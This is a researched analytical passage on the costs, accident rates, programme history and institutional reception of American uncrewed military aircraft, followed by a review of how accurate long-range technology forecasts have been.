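By these figures, software that did all the flying and aimed the cameras would replace 26 people and leave 82. Automatic take-off and landing, which the US Army already uses on its own version of the Predator, would replace only six.

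Drones look better when staffing is divided by hours flown. At its peak the Reaper fleet flew almost 1,500 hours per aircraft a year, while crewed surveillance aircraft typically flew 400 to 800. With 27 people per aircraft, 1,500 hours a year is 18 people per 1,000 flying hours. A crewed aircraft with the same number of staff but only 600 hours a year would need 45 per 1,000. Wartime demand explains some of the difference, since one crewed type, the small propeller-driven MC-12, also passed 1,500 hours for a few years. Personnel for each Reaper cost about as much as for each F-22 fighter.

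The Air Force used the extra capacity to add surveillance rather than to cut crewed flights. Its crewed U-2 spy planes flew about 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017. The uncrewed Global Hawk, which does much of the same work, passed 32,000 hours in 2015 without reducing the U-2's hours. Predators and Reapers together flew 385,000 hours in 2017, about six times as many as all the crewed surveillance aircraft. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010) found that the Air Force and Army were buying drones without full plans for the staff and buildings to support them.

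### What an hour costs

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) made the most careful cost comparison in *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), which covers the uncrewed Global Hawk and the Navy's P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737 airliner. Neither is a fighter or a bomber, but no uncrewed fighter has been in service long enough for such a comparison.

Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) quotes CBO's dollar figures, which show that a Global Hawk cost 22 per cent less to buy than a P-8 and 38 per cent less per hour to run. When CBO included the purchase price, spread over all the hours each aircraft would fly, the saving per hour fell to 17 per cent.

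The saving shrinks because Global Hawks wear out or crash sooner than P-8s. CBO's figures imply that each Global Hawk flies about 14,500 hours in its life, against nearly 25,000 for a P-8, so its purchase price is spread over fewer hours. Keating, Kerman and Arthur (2022), in *A Note on Estimating the Relative Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, warn that comparing running costs alone may for this reason make uncrewed aircraft look cheaper than they are.

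A flying hour is useful only if the aircraft spends it over the area to be watched. Suppose that area is about 1,240 nautical miles from base. A Global Hawk might spend 8 hours of a 24-hour flight getting there and back, and a faster P-8 might spend 5 hours of a 10-hour flight. The Global Hawk would then cost 38 per cent less per useful hour, but the P-8 also carries torpedoes and a crew who can hunt submarines. The P-8 would be the better buy if an hour of its work were worth more than 1.6 times an hour of the Global Hawk's.

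The Reaper is far cheaper than either. Its price was $20.4 million in 2009 dollars, excluding development, according to GAO figures, and CBO put its running cost at roughly $5,000 an hour or less. But CBO found much the same running cost for the RC-26, a small crewed propeller aircraft. Much of the Reaper's low cost therefore seems to come from being small and slow rather than from having nobody aboard.

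The last two Reaper entries below assume that the aircraft lasts as many flying hours as a Global Hawk and that, because it is slower, it spends half of a 24-hour flight travelling.

| Measure | Reaper | Global Hawk | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $20 million, without development | $239 million | $307 million |
| Running cost per flying hour | About $5,000 or less | $18,700 | $29,900 |
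| Running cost and purchase price, per flying hour | About $6,400 | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Running cost and purchase price, per useful hour in the example | About $12,800 | $52,800 | $84,600 |

Combat losses can change this ranking. Roughly one Reaper was lost per 400 hours flown over Iran. At that rate, replacing lost aircraft at the 2009 price would cost $51,000 per flight hour, ten times the running cost. A Reaper over Iran therefore cost more per hour than a P-8 does in peacetime. It could still be the right aircraft to send, since a P-8 would have put about nine people at risk.

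### Accidents

Drones also crash more often in peacetime. In the five years to September 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours, nearly five times the U-2's rate of 3.0. The Global Hawk's rate was lower, at 2.3 losses per 100,000 hours between 1994 and 2019.

The Air Force's crewed aircraft had 0.94 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2021, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022). Class A, the most serious category, at the time covered accidents that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $2.5 million of damage. Because some aircraft flew again after Class A accidents, the Air Force probably lost crewed aircraft at a lower rate than this.

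CBO noted that the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft had fallen over time, and later figures are consistent with that. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) reported that the Reaper had ten accidents in the two most serious classes in fiscal 2023, more than any other aircraft type, but Reapers also fly many hours. Even if they flew only half as many hours that year as Predators and Reapers had flown in 2017, their rate would be about 5 accidents per 100,000 hours, including accidents that left an aircraft repairable. The early Predator's rate was nearly three times as high, even though it counted only aircraft lost.

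Accident rates per flight hour make aircraft that fly long missions look safer, because take-off and landing are especially dangerous and a long flight has only one of each. If a Predator flight lasted 20 hours and a U-2 flight nine, the figures to 2005 would mean one Predator lost in about 350 flights and one U-2 in about 3,700. The gap would be more than ten to one per flight, compared with five to one per hour.

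The Predator crashed six times as often as the Global Hawk, but its crashes cost less per flying hour because the aircraft was much cheaper. Based on GAO's figures, a Predator cost about $8 million and a Global Hawk $110 million, excluding development. At the loss rates above, crashes cost about $1,100 per flying hour for the Predator and $2,500 for the Global Hawk.

### Cost growth and delay

In July 2009 GAO reviewed ten uncrewed programmes, eight for aircraft and two for sensors. Their estimated development costs had risen by 37 per cent after adjusting for inflation, and the Global Hawk accounted for $2.7 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. The table covers the seven aircraft that the armed forces planned to buy in quantity and leaves out the Navy's X-47B, which was a demonstrator.

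| Programme | Change in development cost | Change in price per aircraft | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | +264% | +66% | 34 months |
| Reaper | +97% | +32% | 4 months early |
| Shadow, a small Army drone | +80% | +28% | 3 months early |
| Sky Warrior, the Army's Predator | +71% | −9% | 47 months |
| Predator | +60% | −41% | None |
| Fire Scout, a Navy helicopter drone | +5% | +7% | 12 months |
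| BAMS, the Navy's Global Hawk | 0% | 0% | 16 months |

The total of 37 per cent makes the record look better than it was. BAMS and the X-47B, both young programmes with little time to overrun, accounted for half of the total original estimate. Development costs for the other eight programmes had grown by 72 per cent.

Development costs grew about as much in uncrewed programmes as in other weapon programmes. That year GAO surveyed 96 major weapon programmes, from ships to crewed aircraft, and found that their development costs had grown by 42 per cent. That figure also includes young programmes, so it is fairer to compare it with the 37 per cent than with the 72. The estimated cost of developing the F-35 rose from $34.4 billion in 2001 to $55.2 billion in 2012, or 60 per cent before allowing for inflation. Its first squadron became operational in 2015, about five years late.

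GAO found that four of seven uncrewed aircraft programmes were late, by an average of 27 months, compared with 21 months for other major programmes. The remaining three were on time or early, and including them lowers the average to about 15 months. If GAO's 21-month average also included programmes that were on time, uncrewed aircraft were delayed less than other programmes.

GAO blamed Global Hawk's problems on a change of airframe. The Air Force began the programme in 2001 with a design it had already demonstrated, but switched within a year to a larger, unproven one. GAO also found that the Reaper's price rose partly because the Air Force added missiles and a new engine control. The Predator went straight from demonstration to production with little testing, which avoided delay but left its first crews with unreliable communications and poor targeting. The Predator's price fell mainly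 because the planned order grew from 48 aircraft to 320.

### The best case for savings

The clearest saving is in training pilots. CSIS cites some estimates that training a pilot for remotely piloted aircraft costs 95 per cent less than traditional pilot training. At that rate, training all 13 remote pilots in a combat line would cost less than training one pilot of a crewed aircraft.

Cutting peacetime flying offers a larger saving, which planners had in mind when they wanted to store the UCAV in crates. The Reaper never produced this saving, because commanders wanted it in the air every day and its operators needed real flights as well as simulators. In 2010 GAO reported a Pentagon estimate that the armed forces would need more than a million flight hours in the United States in 2013 to train people on uncrewed aircraft. GAO also found that simulators at the time had limited capabilities.

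The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a better candidate, because the Air Force plans to fly it little in peacetime. The service's preferred home for a CCA unit is Beale Air Force Base in California. It expects the fleet to need a "substantially lower" number of airmen than other weapon systems, according to a statement on DVIDS, the US military's news service. This is plausible, because maintainers were the largest group of Reaper staff, and an aircraft that rarely flies needs less repair. In a war, CCAs would fly often and need many more maintainers. CSIS suggested placing aircraft of this kind in reserve units, whose part-time staff cost less in peacetime.

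Supporters also argue that an air force can afford to lose uncrewed aircraft. If a CCA costs a third as much as a fighter, its losses cost less per flight as long as the enemy shoots it down less than three times as often. Accepting such losses is different from planning to use each aircraft only once. RAND found that reusable uncrewed aircraft were much cheaper than single-use ones if a war required more than a few flights. Single-use aircraft cost less only if they flew very few times, losses stayed high for long periods or recovery was very expensive.

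Officials put the price of the first CCAs below the $30 million goal, which so far supports the case for savings. The smaller Valkyrie costs $6 million to $8 million without certain mission systems, according to *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026). That is at least twice what its designers aimed for, but a small fraction of a fighter's price.

Development adds a good deal to the CCA's price. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had spent almost $1.91 billion on development since fiscal 2024 and requested another $1.37 billion for 2027. Spread over the 150 aircraft now on order, that comes to about $22 million each, nearly as much as the aircraft itself. The Air Force now plans to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*), which would bring the figure to less than $7 million each,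 and some of the money is for later versions.

Supporting the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will cost more than developing them. *CCA Sticker Shock* (Sharp, 2025) describes estimates based on a confidential survey of experts in government and industry. The whole programme would cost $35 billion to $55 billion through 2045 at $9 million per aircraft, and $80 billion to $125 billion at $37 million. The total little more than doubles when the price per aircraft roughly quadruples, which means that much of the cost must lie outside the airframe. Sharp names software and logistics as the most likely sources of unexpected costs. He still considers the CCA fairly affordable, at under 5 per cent of Air Force spending over ten years.

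Crewed fighters are expensive to support too. GAO reported in 2026 that sustaining the American F-35 fleet would cost an estimated $1.6 trillion over its lifetime, or about $640 million for each of some 2,500 aircraft. If the Air Force bought 1,000 CCAs, even Sharp's highest total would come to $125 million each, including purchase. The F-35 estimate covers decades more, so the true gap is smaller, but CCAs could still bring a real saving.

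The Air Force would achieve that saving only if it left its CCAs on the ground in peacetime. Commanders may want them for patrols, exercises and shows of force, much as they wanted Reapers for surveillance. Every extra flight would require some of the fuel, repairs and maintainers that the plan leaves out.

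## Whether pilots, services and doctrine held uncrewed aircraft back

High costs and frequent crashes would explain much of the delay by themselves if the people choosing aircraft weighed them fairly. A popular view is that they did not, because pilots run air forces and protected crewed aircraft to preserve their own careers and way of life. American officers call this bias the "white scarf syndrome".

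If pilots held uncrewed aircraft back, armies and navies, whose leaders are mostly not pilots, should have adopted them before air forces did. Countries where outsiders could overrule pilots should have adopted them earlier than other countries. Within pilot-led air forces, uncrewed projects should have been underfunded, and pilots should usually have been the ones who cancelled them.

### Who paid

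The fullest test is Ehrhard's history, which uses declassified files and interviews to trace American uncrewed aircraft from 1960 to 2000. He looked for cases of pilots obstructing these aircraft and reported finding "none of any consequence".

Much of this history was secret for decades. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran American spy satellites, also developed uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft with the CIA and the Air Force. Its name was classified until 1992. Intelligence budgets supplied more than 40 per cent of American spending on uncrewed aircraft over a forty-year period, twice as much as the next largest contributor. The Air Force flew the aircraft and lent officers to manage the programmes, almost entirely out of public view.

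Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* credits the Air Force with two-thirds of American spending on uncrewed aircraft between 1954 and 2000. That share seems to include money from intelligence budgets. If those budgets supplied a little over 40 per cent and no other source supplied more than half as much, the Air Force's own budget cannot have supplied much more than 20 per cent, and the total approaches two-thirds only when the two are combined. The Air Force's acceptance of aircraft that others paid for does not show that it would have given up fighters to buy them.

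The magazine belongs to the Air Force Association, whose Mitchell Institute published the study. Ehrhard was a retired Air Force colonel and was advising the head of the service when the study came out. But the research began as a doctoral dissertation, and much of it embarrasses the Air Force, so readers can use his evidence to check his conclusion.

### Pilots compete for a drone

In 1961 General Curtis LeMay, the bomber pilot who led the Air Force, backed a $70 million plan for a reconnaissance drone called Red Wagon. Harold Brown, the civilian in charge of Pentagon research, blocked it to protect funding for a crewed spy plane.

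The NRO then paid for a cheaper conversion of the Firebee target drone, which became the Lightning Bug. When officers offered it around the Air Force in 1962, the head of Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, replied that he "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". Several offices in Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, also turned it down before the command's director of operations, also a pilot, accepted it on the spot. The fighter commander's answer plainly shows resistance, but it had little effect because Strategic Air Command took the drone.

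During the Cuban missile crisis that October, LeMay stopped the drone's first combat flight while the launch aircraft was taxiing to the runway. The drone's supporters had asked him to, because they had only two drones and did not want to reveal them to the Soviet Union over Cuba.

General John Ryan was sceptical of drones at first. When LeMay ordered him to get to know the secret ones, he flew to Florida and put his hand on one. He announced that he had touched "that little son-of-a-bitch" and could now leave, then flew back to Omaha. Within two years he had asked for a version that could photograph North Vietnam from beneath the monsoon cloud. As head of the Air Force from 1969 to 1973, he greatly expanded work on uncrewed aircraft and sent an officer round the world to persuade the service's most senior generals of their value.

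By then the fighter commanders wanted the drones too. They spent about ten years trying to take them from Strategic Air Command and succeeded in July 1976. Officers seldom fight that long for a machine they mean to suppress, so the commanders probably did not intend to suppress the drones, although they may have wanted control of a rival to crewed aircraft.

The drones they fought over were expensive. The United States built more than 1,000 Lightning Bugs for about $1.1 billion, or roughly $310,000 for each of their 3,500 combat flights, before operating costs. Operating the low-altitude drones cost another $250 million in 1969 alone. The NRO could afford this, but the Air Force could not have paid for it for long out of its ordinary budget.

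### The boom of the 1970s and its collapse

Several things made remotely piloted aircraft look promising around 1970. Soviet-built missiles were shooting down American crews, and North Vietnam used its prisoners as a bargaining chip. It returned 591 Americans, most of them airmen, under the 1973 peace agreement. Microprocessors were beginning to make it practical to send a pilot's view to the ground. John Foster, who now ran Pentagon research and flew radio-controlled models as a hobby, promised very low costs. RAND predicted that an attack drone would cost $200,000, though simpler cruise missiles then cost more than $1 million.

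The Air Force pursued uncrewed aircraft more enthusiastically than any other service. By 1972 it directed 14 of the 16 major American programmes. In 1974 it requested almost $40 million for research on them, 97 per cent of the total requested by all the services and DARPA. Army and Marine Corps headquarters complained that the Air Force gave them poor reconnaissance, but neither service had a group of officers pressing for it to have its own drones. These figures contradict the prediction that soldiers would take up uncrewed aircraft first.

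The Air Force's first big project of the decade, Compass Dwell, was a powered glider meant to watch Warsaw Pact forces from 40,000 feet for 28 hours. One prototype stayed up for almost that long, but neither competing design met both targets. European air traffic authorities would not allow regular flights above airliners. The Air Force dropped Compass Dwell in 1973 for Compass Cope, a larger jet drone.

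The Compass Cope drone's development cost doubled to $156 million, and two aircraft crashed. The drone's main payload, a device for locating enemy radars, grew too heavy for it to carry. Tactical Air Command supported the drone until 1975, then proposed putting the device on an enlarged version of the crewed U-2. A House committee removed the drone's funding in May 1977.

The BGM-34C was the most ambitious project, because it would have carried weapons as well as cameras and jammers. The Air Force planned to buy 145 to succeed the Lightning Bug. These drones would still have needed large transport aircraft to launch them and helicopters to catch them, and neither was likely to survive near the front in a European war. A unit able to make 18 jamming flights a day would have cost $35.3 million a year to run, or nearly $2 million for each daily flight. A wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million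 a year and could make hundreds of flights a day. Even at 200 flights a day, the wing would have cost $125,000 a year for each daily flight, about one-sixteenth as much. The two aircraft did different jobs, but the gap is too large for that difference to matter much.

A joint Air Force and Army study, begun in December 1977, recommended cancelling the drone. Air Force headquarters cut five years of planned research on remotely piloted aircraft from $500 million to $150 million, and spent some of the savings on spare parts and a crewed jamming aircraft, the EF-111A. Tactical Air Command objected strongly but lost, and in March 1979 the Air Force disbanded its drone group. The command's objection suggests that its fighter pilots were not trying to get rid of the drones.

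### Navigation, satellites, treaties and airspace

Ehrhard attributes the failures mainly to the machines' limitations and the strengths of their competitors. Poor navigation, for example, badly hampered the Lightning Bug, which drifted off course. A radio-based system improved its accuracy in 1972, but an enemy could jam the signals.

Poor navigation also limited the length of a drone's wings. Mets (2010), in *RPAs*, explains that the Lightning Bug relied on its launch aircraft for navigation as well as take-off. A drone carried under another aircraft's wing cannot have the long wings needed to stay up for a day or more. GPS removed that restriction and allowed drones to use runways. It reached full operation in the mid-1990s, just as the Predator, the first operational American drone to use it, entered service. Pilots ran the Air Force before and after, so a change in leadership cannot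 explain the timing.

Satellites also took over much of the work that the most expensive drones had been designed to do. The D-21, built to cross China at four times the speed of sound, flew four missions between 1969 and 1971 and returned no usable film. Compass Arrow, meant for the same targets, was bid at $35 million but ended up costing $250 million. The NRO received 20 of the planned 100 aircraft, and none flew a mission. President Nixon stopped flights over China in July 1971, before his visit, but satellites could keep photographing the country without entering its airspace.

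Over defended targets, drones had to compete with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. The F-117, a crewed stealth bomber, could reach such targets without a radio link that an enemy might jam. The Air Force supported the F-117, though not unanimously. The service resisted the air-launched cruise missile, which threatened its case for a new bomber, the B-1, and civilians had to push the missile through. Yet bomber generals had built up the ballistic missile force, which took over more of their work than any drone did. They seem to have objected less to removing crews than to losing a particular aircraft they wanted to buy.

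Arms control is a weaker explanation for the collapse than Ehrhard suggests. The SALT II treaty would have counted the BGM-34C as a nuclear cruise missile, because the drone could fly more than 600 kilometres and had carried weapons in tests. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in June 1979, three months after the drone group disbanded, so only the negotiations, which began in 1972, could have contributed. A later treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched, weapon-carrying drones with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Neither treaty restricted drones that carried only cameras, and those had failed as well.

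Air traffic rules did restrict drones with cameras. The rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, which a drone with nobody aboard could not do. American rules required a crewed escort up to 18,000 feet, and Germany and Belgium doubted they would allow regular drone flights at all. In the 1990s American regulators refused to relax the rule around Beale Air Force Base in California, the Air Force's first choice of base for its Predators, so the squadron went to the Nevada desert instead.

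### Aircraft with too few defenders

A new weapon needs supporters at every level, from flight-line mechanics and crews to the chief of staff. American drones lacked this support until the 1990s. NRO funding made the problem worse because it let the Air Force operate drones without finding room for them in its own budget. Secrecy also kept most officers from learning about them.

The Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System (AARS) shows what could happen to a drone programme without a committed owner. In the 1980s the NRO, the CIA and the Air Force set out to build a stealthy drone that could watch Soviet mobile missiles for days. To keep enough sponsors, its managers accepted each one's requirements. By some accounts its wingspan was 250 feet and the plan was to buy only eight, for $10 billion. David Kier, who managed the programme, said that it "had to do everything but milk the cow". Air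 Force officials were so nervous about its software that they reportedly insisted on a pilot in the flying prototype. The Air Force withdrew its money after the Cold War, and intelligence officials ended the programme in December 1992.

The B-2 bomber and the Milstar communications satellite, designed to hunt the same missiles alongside AARS, survived. They were also very expensive, but they had the backing of powerful groups inside the Air Force that Ehrhard describes as "culturally and operationally attuned" to such machines. That description gives culture more weight than his conclusion does. Too few officers cared enough about AARS to save it, so the program could end without anyone sabotaging it.

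Some of this neglect applied to reconnaissance in general. The Air Force also let its crewed reconnaissance jets age, and one senior fighter pilot said during the budget cuts of the 1990s that the service could not afford "to have anything but shooters". But the Air Force kept asking for a medium-range reconnaissance drone it was developing with the Navy, even after the Navy pulled out. The programme's estimated cost more than quadrupled to $2.3 billion, and Pentagon civilians cancelled it in October 1993.

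The delay left the Air Force as the only American service without a drone in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps had the Pioneer, a small aircraft of Israeli origin that spotted targets for guns. This is the best evidence for the prediction about services, though the Pioneer was a simple machine that did little of what a combat aircraft does.

The Predator gives the pilot-bias explanation more support. Pentagon officials and the Joint Staff started it with almost no help from the services, and the Air Force at first declined to run it over Bosnia. General Ronald Fogleman, who led the Air Force from 1994, then decided to take it over, partly because Congress liked it and partly because he expected the Army to "screw it up". He formed a squadron in 1995, before the Air Force had the aircraft. Ehrhard concedes that the Predator "would never have been built under the service-centric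 approach", but he also shows that making the prototype dependable took a lot of Air Force money. Captain Allan Rutherford, who insisted that military pilots fly the Predator, was a Navy officer and not a pilot.

Comparing countries gives little support to the idea that pilots and their services held uncrewed aircraft back. Israel's air force was also led by pilots, yet it used drones as decoys in 1973 and 1982. Mets points out that Israel fought close to home. It did not have to ship its drones overseas and could reach them by direct radio link. Civilian leaders in Britain and the Soviet Union overruled their air forces around 1960, but they bought missiles instead of reusable drones, and both countries went back to ordering crewed aircraft.

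In a 2010 talk, Ehrhard called interest in drones "a cyclical phenomenon", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and suggested that the next decline might follow the withdrawal from Afghanistan. He was half right, because the Air Force planned to retire the Reaper but was also developing a new uncrewed jet to fly with its fighters.

### The case that users resisted

Larm (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ehrhard, arguing in *Expendable Remotely Piloted Vehicles for Strategic Offensive Airpower Roles* that lack of support from users had restricted drones more than technology had. Larm was an Air Force intelligence officer and wrote the study as a thesis at the service's own school.

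His oldest example is from the US Navy, which successfully tested attack drones in the Second World War. Admiral Jack Towers, the head of naval aviation, opposed producing them until they had proved superior to crewed aircraft in combat. That was nearly impossible, since a weapon has to be produced before it can prove much in combat. His demand shows a bias subtler than sabotage, because it held drones to a standard that crewed aircraft had never faced.

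Larm also quotes a 1981 GAO study, which found that remotely piloted aircraft suffered "from the attitude of the users and not from technological drawbacks". He repeats an accusation that the Air Force suppressed a 1974 study because it showed that drones could do several of the pilots' missions better and more cheaply. He argues that support faded once Tactical Air Command took control in 1976. This is too simple, because by Ehrhard's account the command opposed the cuts, although it had already given up on Compass Cope.

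Some of Larm's evidence for reluctance is evidence of poor equipment. He cites General James Hughes, who complained in 1977 that the drone and its launch aircraft were antiquated, and that recovering the drone and preparing it to fly again took too long. These are technical objections, and better equipment might have changed Hughes's mind. Larm admits that many sources assert reluctance but "offer no proof", and he ends with the milder charge that the Air Force was indifferent.

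Bias against uncrewed aircraft would be hard to prove. *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Clark, 2000) notes that decision makers may not realise how far their biases influence them, so even a survey might not reveal their true attitudes. The same difficulty affects Ehrhard's search for obstruction. Officers rarely write down that they rejected an aircraft because it had no cockpit, and those he interviewed had reason to remember themselves as open-minded. Mets, a former Air Force pilot, thought pilot culture explained the neglect of uncrewed aircraft after Vietnam "to some extent", alongside cost and navigation.

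Robert Gates made the most prominent complaint in 2008, when he was defence secretary. He recalled that when he ran the CIA in 1992, the Air Force "would not co-fund with CIA a vehicle without a pilot". He did not name the aircraft, but if it was AARS, as the preface to Ehrhard's study suggests, the service had good reason to hesitate over a drone that might cost $1 billion. In the same speech Gates said that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". The technical excuses were much weaker by then, because the Predator had been working for years. The Air Force was short of trained crews, but the number it trained was partly its own choice.

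The Air Force proposed cutting most of the money for its uncrewed combat aircraft in the fiscal 2004 budget, and the defence secretary's office had to intervene, as would be expected if pilot bias were holding the aircraft back. But the aircraft's shortcomings could also explain the proposal. The Air Force had decided that the aircraft was too small, and most of its technology was far from ready.

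### Promotions and trust

If pilots of crewed aircraft looked down on uncrewed ones, drone pilots should have had worse careers, and for several years they did. GAO reported in 2014 that drone pilots had been promoted at below the average rate for comparable officers in 20 of 24 promotion rounds since 2006. In a 2019 follow-up, it found that their promotion rates had risen and had been broadly similar to those of other pilots since 2013.

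The early gap does not prove that promotion panels were biased, because commanders often sent their less competitive pilots to drone squadrons, and the constant demand for patrols left those pilots little time for the courses that help officers advance. Sending weaker pilots is a sign of the work's low status. Still, low status did not stop the Air Force from expanding its drone force, since the number of drone patrols grew enormously in the same years.

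Some support for crewed aircraft also came from troops on the ground. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, in *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones* (2017), surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help to call them in about which aircraft they would want overhead in different situations. The troops tended to prefer a crewed aircraft to an uncrewed one, above all when friendly forces were under fire. In interviews, some said they trusted a pilot who shared some of the danger and could sense the urgency of the fight.

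Most of these troops were not pilots and had no cockpit jobs to protect, so their answers show that reluctance can have other causes. But their preferences are a poor guide to what an aircraft can do. In Sirte in 2016, Reapers delivered close support within 100 feet of friendly troops. Preferences may change as more troops work with drones, and the survey is too old to show what troops think now.

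### Rules on human judgment

Doctrine and law could have kept people in charge of weapons whatever pilots wanted. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It calls for human judgment over the use of force and a senior review of most such weapons, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 text applies until the update ordered in June 2026 replaces it.

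The directive came after the failures of the last century and the end of the joint strike programme in 2006, so it cannot explain them. It also does not require a person aboard the aircraft, since an operator on the ground can approve a Reaper's shot. The Air Force ordered its Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production while the directive was in force.

The directive is not known to have delayed any American aircraft, but the department does not publish its reviews, so delays may have gone unreported. Companies may also have avoided designs that would need a review. The directive could matter more in a war with heavy jamming, because a drone that loses its link cannot receive a person's approval for a new target. It must either hold its fire or already have approval to choose targets alone.

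The law of war applies whether or not an aircraft has a crew. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties fall on the people who plan and order an attack, who can meet them from outside the aircraft if they have good enough information.

An arms control treaty delayed the arming of the Predator drone. When the Air Force set out to arm it in 2000, government lawyers spent months deciding whether an armed Predator would count as a banned ground-launched cruise missile, as Richard Whittle recounts in *Predator* (2014). They decided it would not, because the aircraft was designed to land and be used again. The Predator fired its first test missile in February 2001.

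### How much each cause explains

The table covers nine American drones whose cancellations Ehrhard describes. Most are reconnaissance aircraft, because the United States built few uncrewed aircraft to carry weapons.

| Drone | Ended | Who ended it | Main reasons | Air Force's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Wagon | 1961 | Pentagon civilian | Money kept for a crewed spy plane | Wanted it |
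| D-21 | 1971 | White House | Failed missions, ban on flights over China | Flew it for the NRO |
| Compass Dwell | 1973 | Air Force | European airspace, performance | Chose another drone |
| Compass Arrow | 1974 | NRO | Cost, delay, satellites | Put it in storage |
| Compass Cope | 1977 | House committee | Cost, crashes, airspace | Had turned to the crewed U-2 |
| BGM-34C | 1977–79 | Air Force headquarters | Cost, too few flights | Divided; fighter command objected |
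| AARS | 1992 | Intelligence officials | Cost, end of the Cold War | Had withdrawn its money |
| Medium-range drone | 1993 | Pentagon civilians | Cost, Navy's withdrawal | Wanted it |
| DarkStar | 1999 | Pentagon civilians | Crash, cost, overlap with another drone | Had reportedly cut its money |

Air Force leaders turned against four of the nine drones (Compass Cope, the BGM-34C, AARS and DarkStar) while crewed aircraft were competing for the same work or money. Those are the cases where a preference for crewed aircraft could have been decisive, but all four drones had also gone over budget or become extremely expensive. In two other cases, the Air Force wanted the drone and civilians stopped it. Nine cases from one historian cannot show precisely how often pilot bias was decisive, but they make it an unlikely main cause.

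Technology and cost explain the most, especially the collapse of the 1970s. Competition from satellites did the most to end long-range spy drones, and competition from stealth aircraft and missiles helped keep drones out of strike missions. Airspace rules seriously damaged two projects. Arms control discouraged armed drones from the late 1970s, but it cannot explain why unarmed ones failed. Rules on human judgment have had no visible effect so far.

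Attitudes probably mattered most after a drone had run into trouble. Crewed aircraft also crash and go over budget, as the F-35 did, and the services usually pay to fix them. DarkStar's engineers spent more than two years correcting the faults exposed by its crash in 1996, and by then few people in the Air Force still wanted it. The Predator also arrived with serious faults, but Fogleman wanted it, and the Air Force paid to fix them.

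## How accurate technology forecasts are, and what a record of failure implies

To judge how far to trust the next forecast about combat aircraft, it helps to know whether past ones did worse than technology forecasts in general, as well as why they failed. Researchers have scored several large sets of long-range forecasts, and the share judged correct ranged from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in the scoring rules.

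### Why the scores differ so much

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, including a magazine article, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A forecast received full marks if anyone in the world had built the system and had proved it in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts received partial marks.

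The average score was 0.76, better than the reputation of such forecasts suggests. The 38 forecasts about sensors, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

The scoring rule was generous, because a forecast could earn full marks even if no army had bought the machine it described in quantity. Six of eight assessors gave full marks to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would "operate unmanned", although armies still put crews in their tanks. Kott and Perconti chose the rule deliberately, since adoption depends on wars and politics as well as on technology. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out purely air and naval technology, so their study did not cover the future of the fighter pilot. Some of the forecasts were also easy to get right. One made in 1991 was that drones would serve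 as scouts, which the Pioneer was already doing in that year's Gulf War.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a much stricter rule to 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded only if its error in timing was no more than 30 per cent of the forecast horizon, so the event in a 20-year forecast could come up to six years early or late. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 per cent) succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17 per cent.

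Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing. The statistics don't support that conclusion for expert opinion, which succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Mullins tested only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and with 58 expert forecasts the difference between 17 and 21 per cent could easily be chance.

Under the same rule, Jack Northrop's 1948 forecast that missiles would be the backbone of the US Air Force by 1960 would have had until late 1963 to come true. American intercontinental missiles did not outnumber bombers until about 1965, so the forecast would have narrowly failed. Ten of the twelve famous forecasts scored earlier named no future year, so they could not have been included in the audit.

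Mullins also found that events came early about as often as late. This does not settle whether forecasters are habitually too optimistic, because an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened, and Mullins could calculate one for just 236 of the 423 forecasts. An event predicted for 1990 that still hasn't happened is left out of the average delay.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that accuracy depended on the forecasting method and the time horizon. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a 1967 list of 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had.

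| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | The technology exists somewhere | Average score 0.76 |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | It arrived by 2000 | Under 50% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
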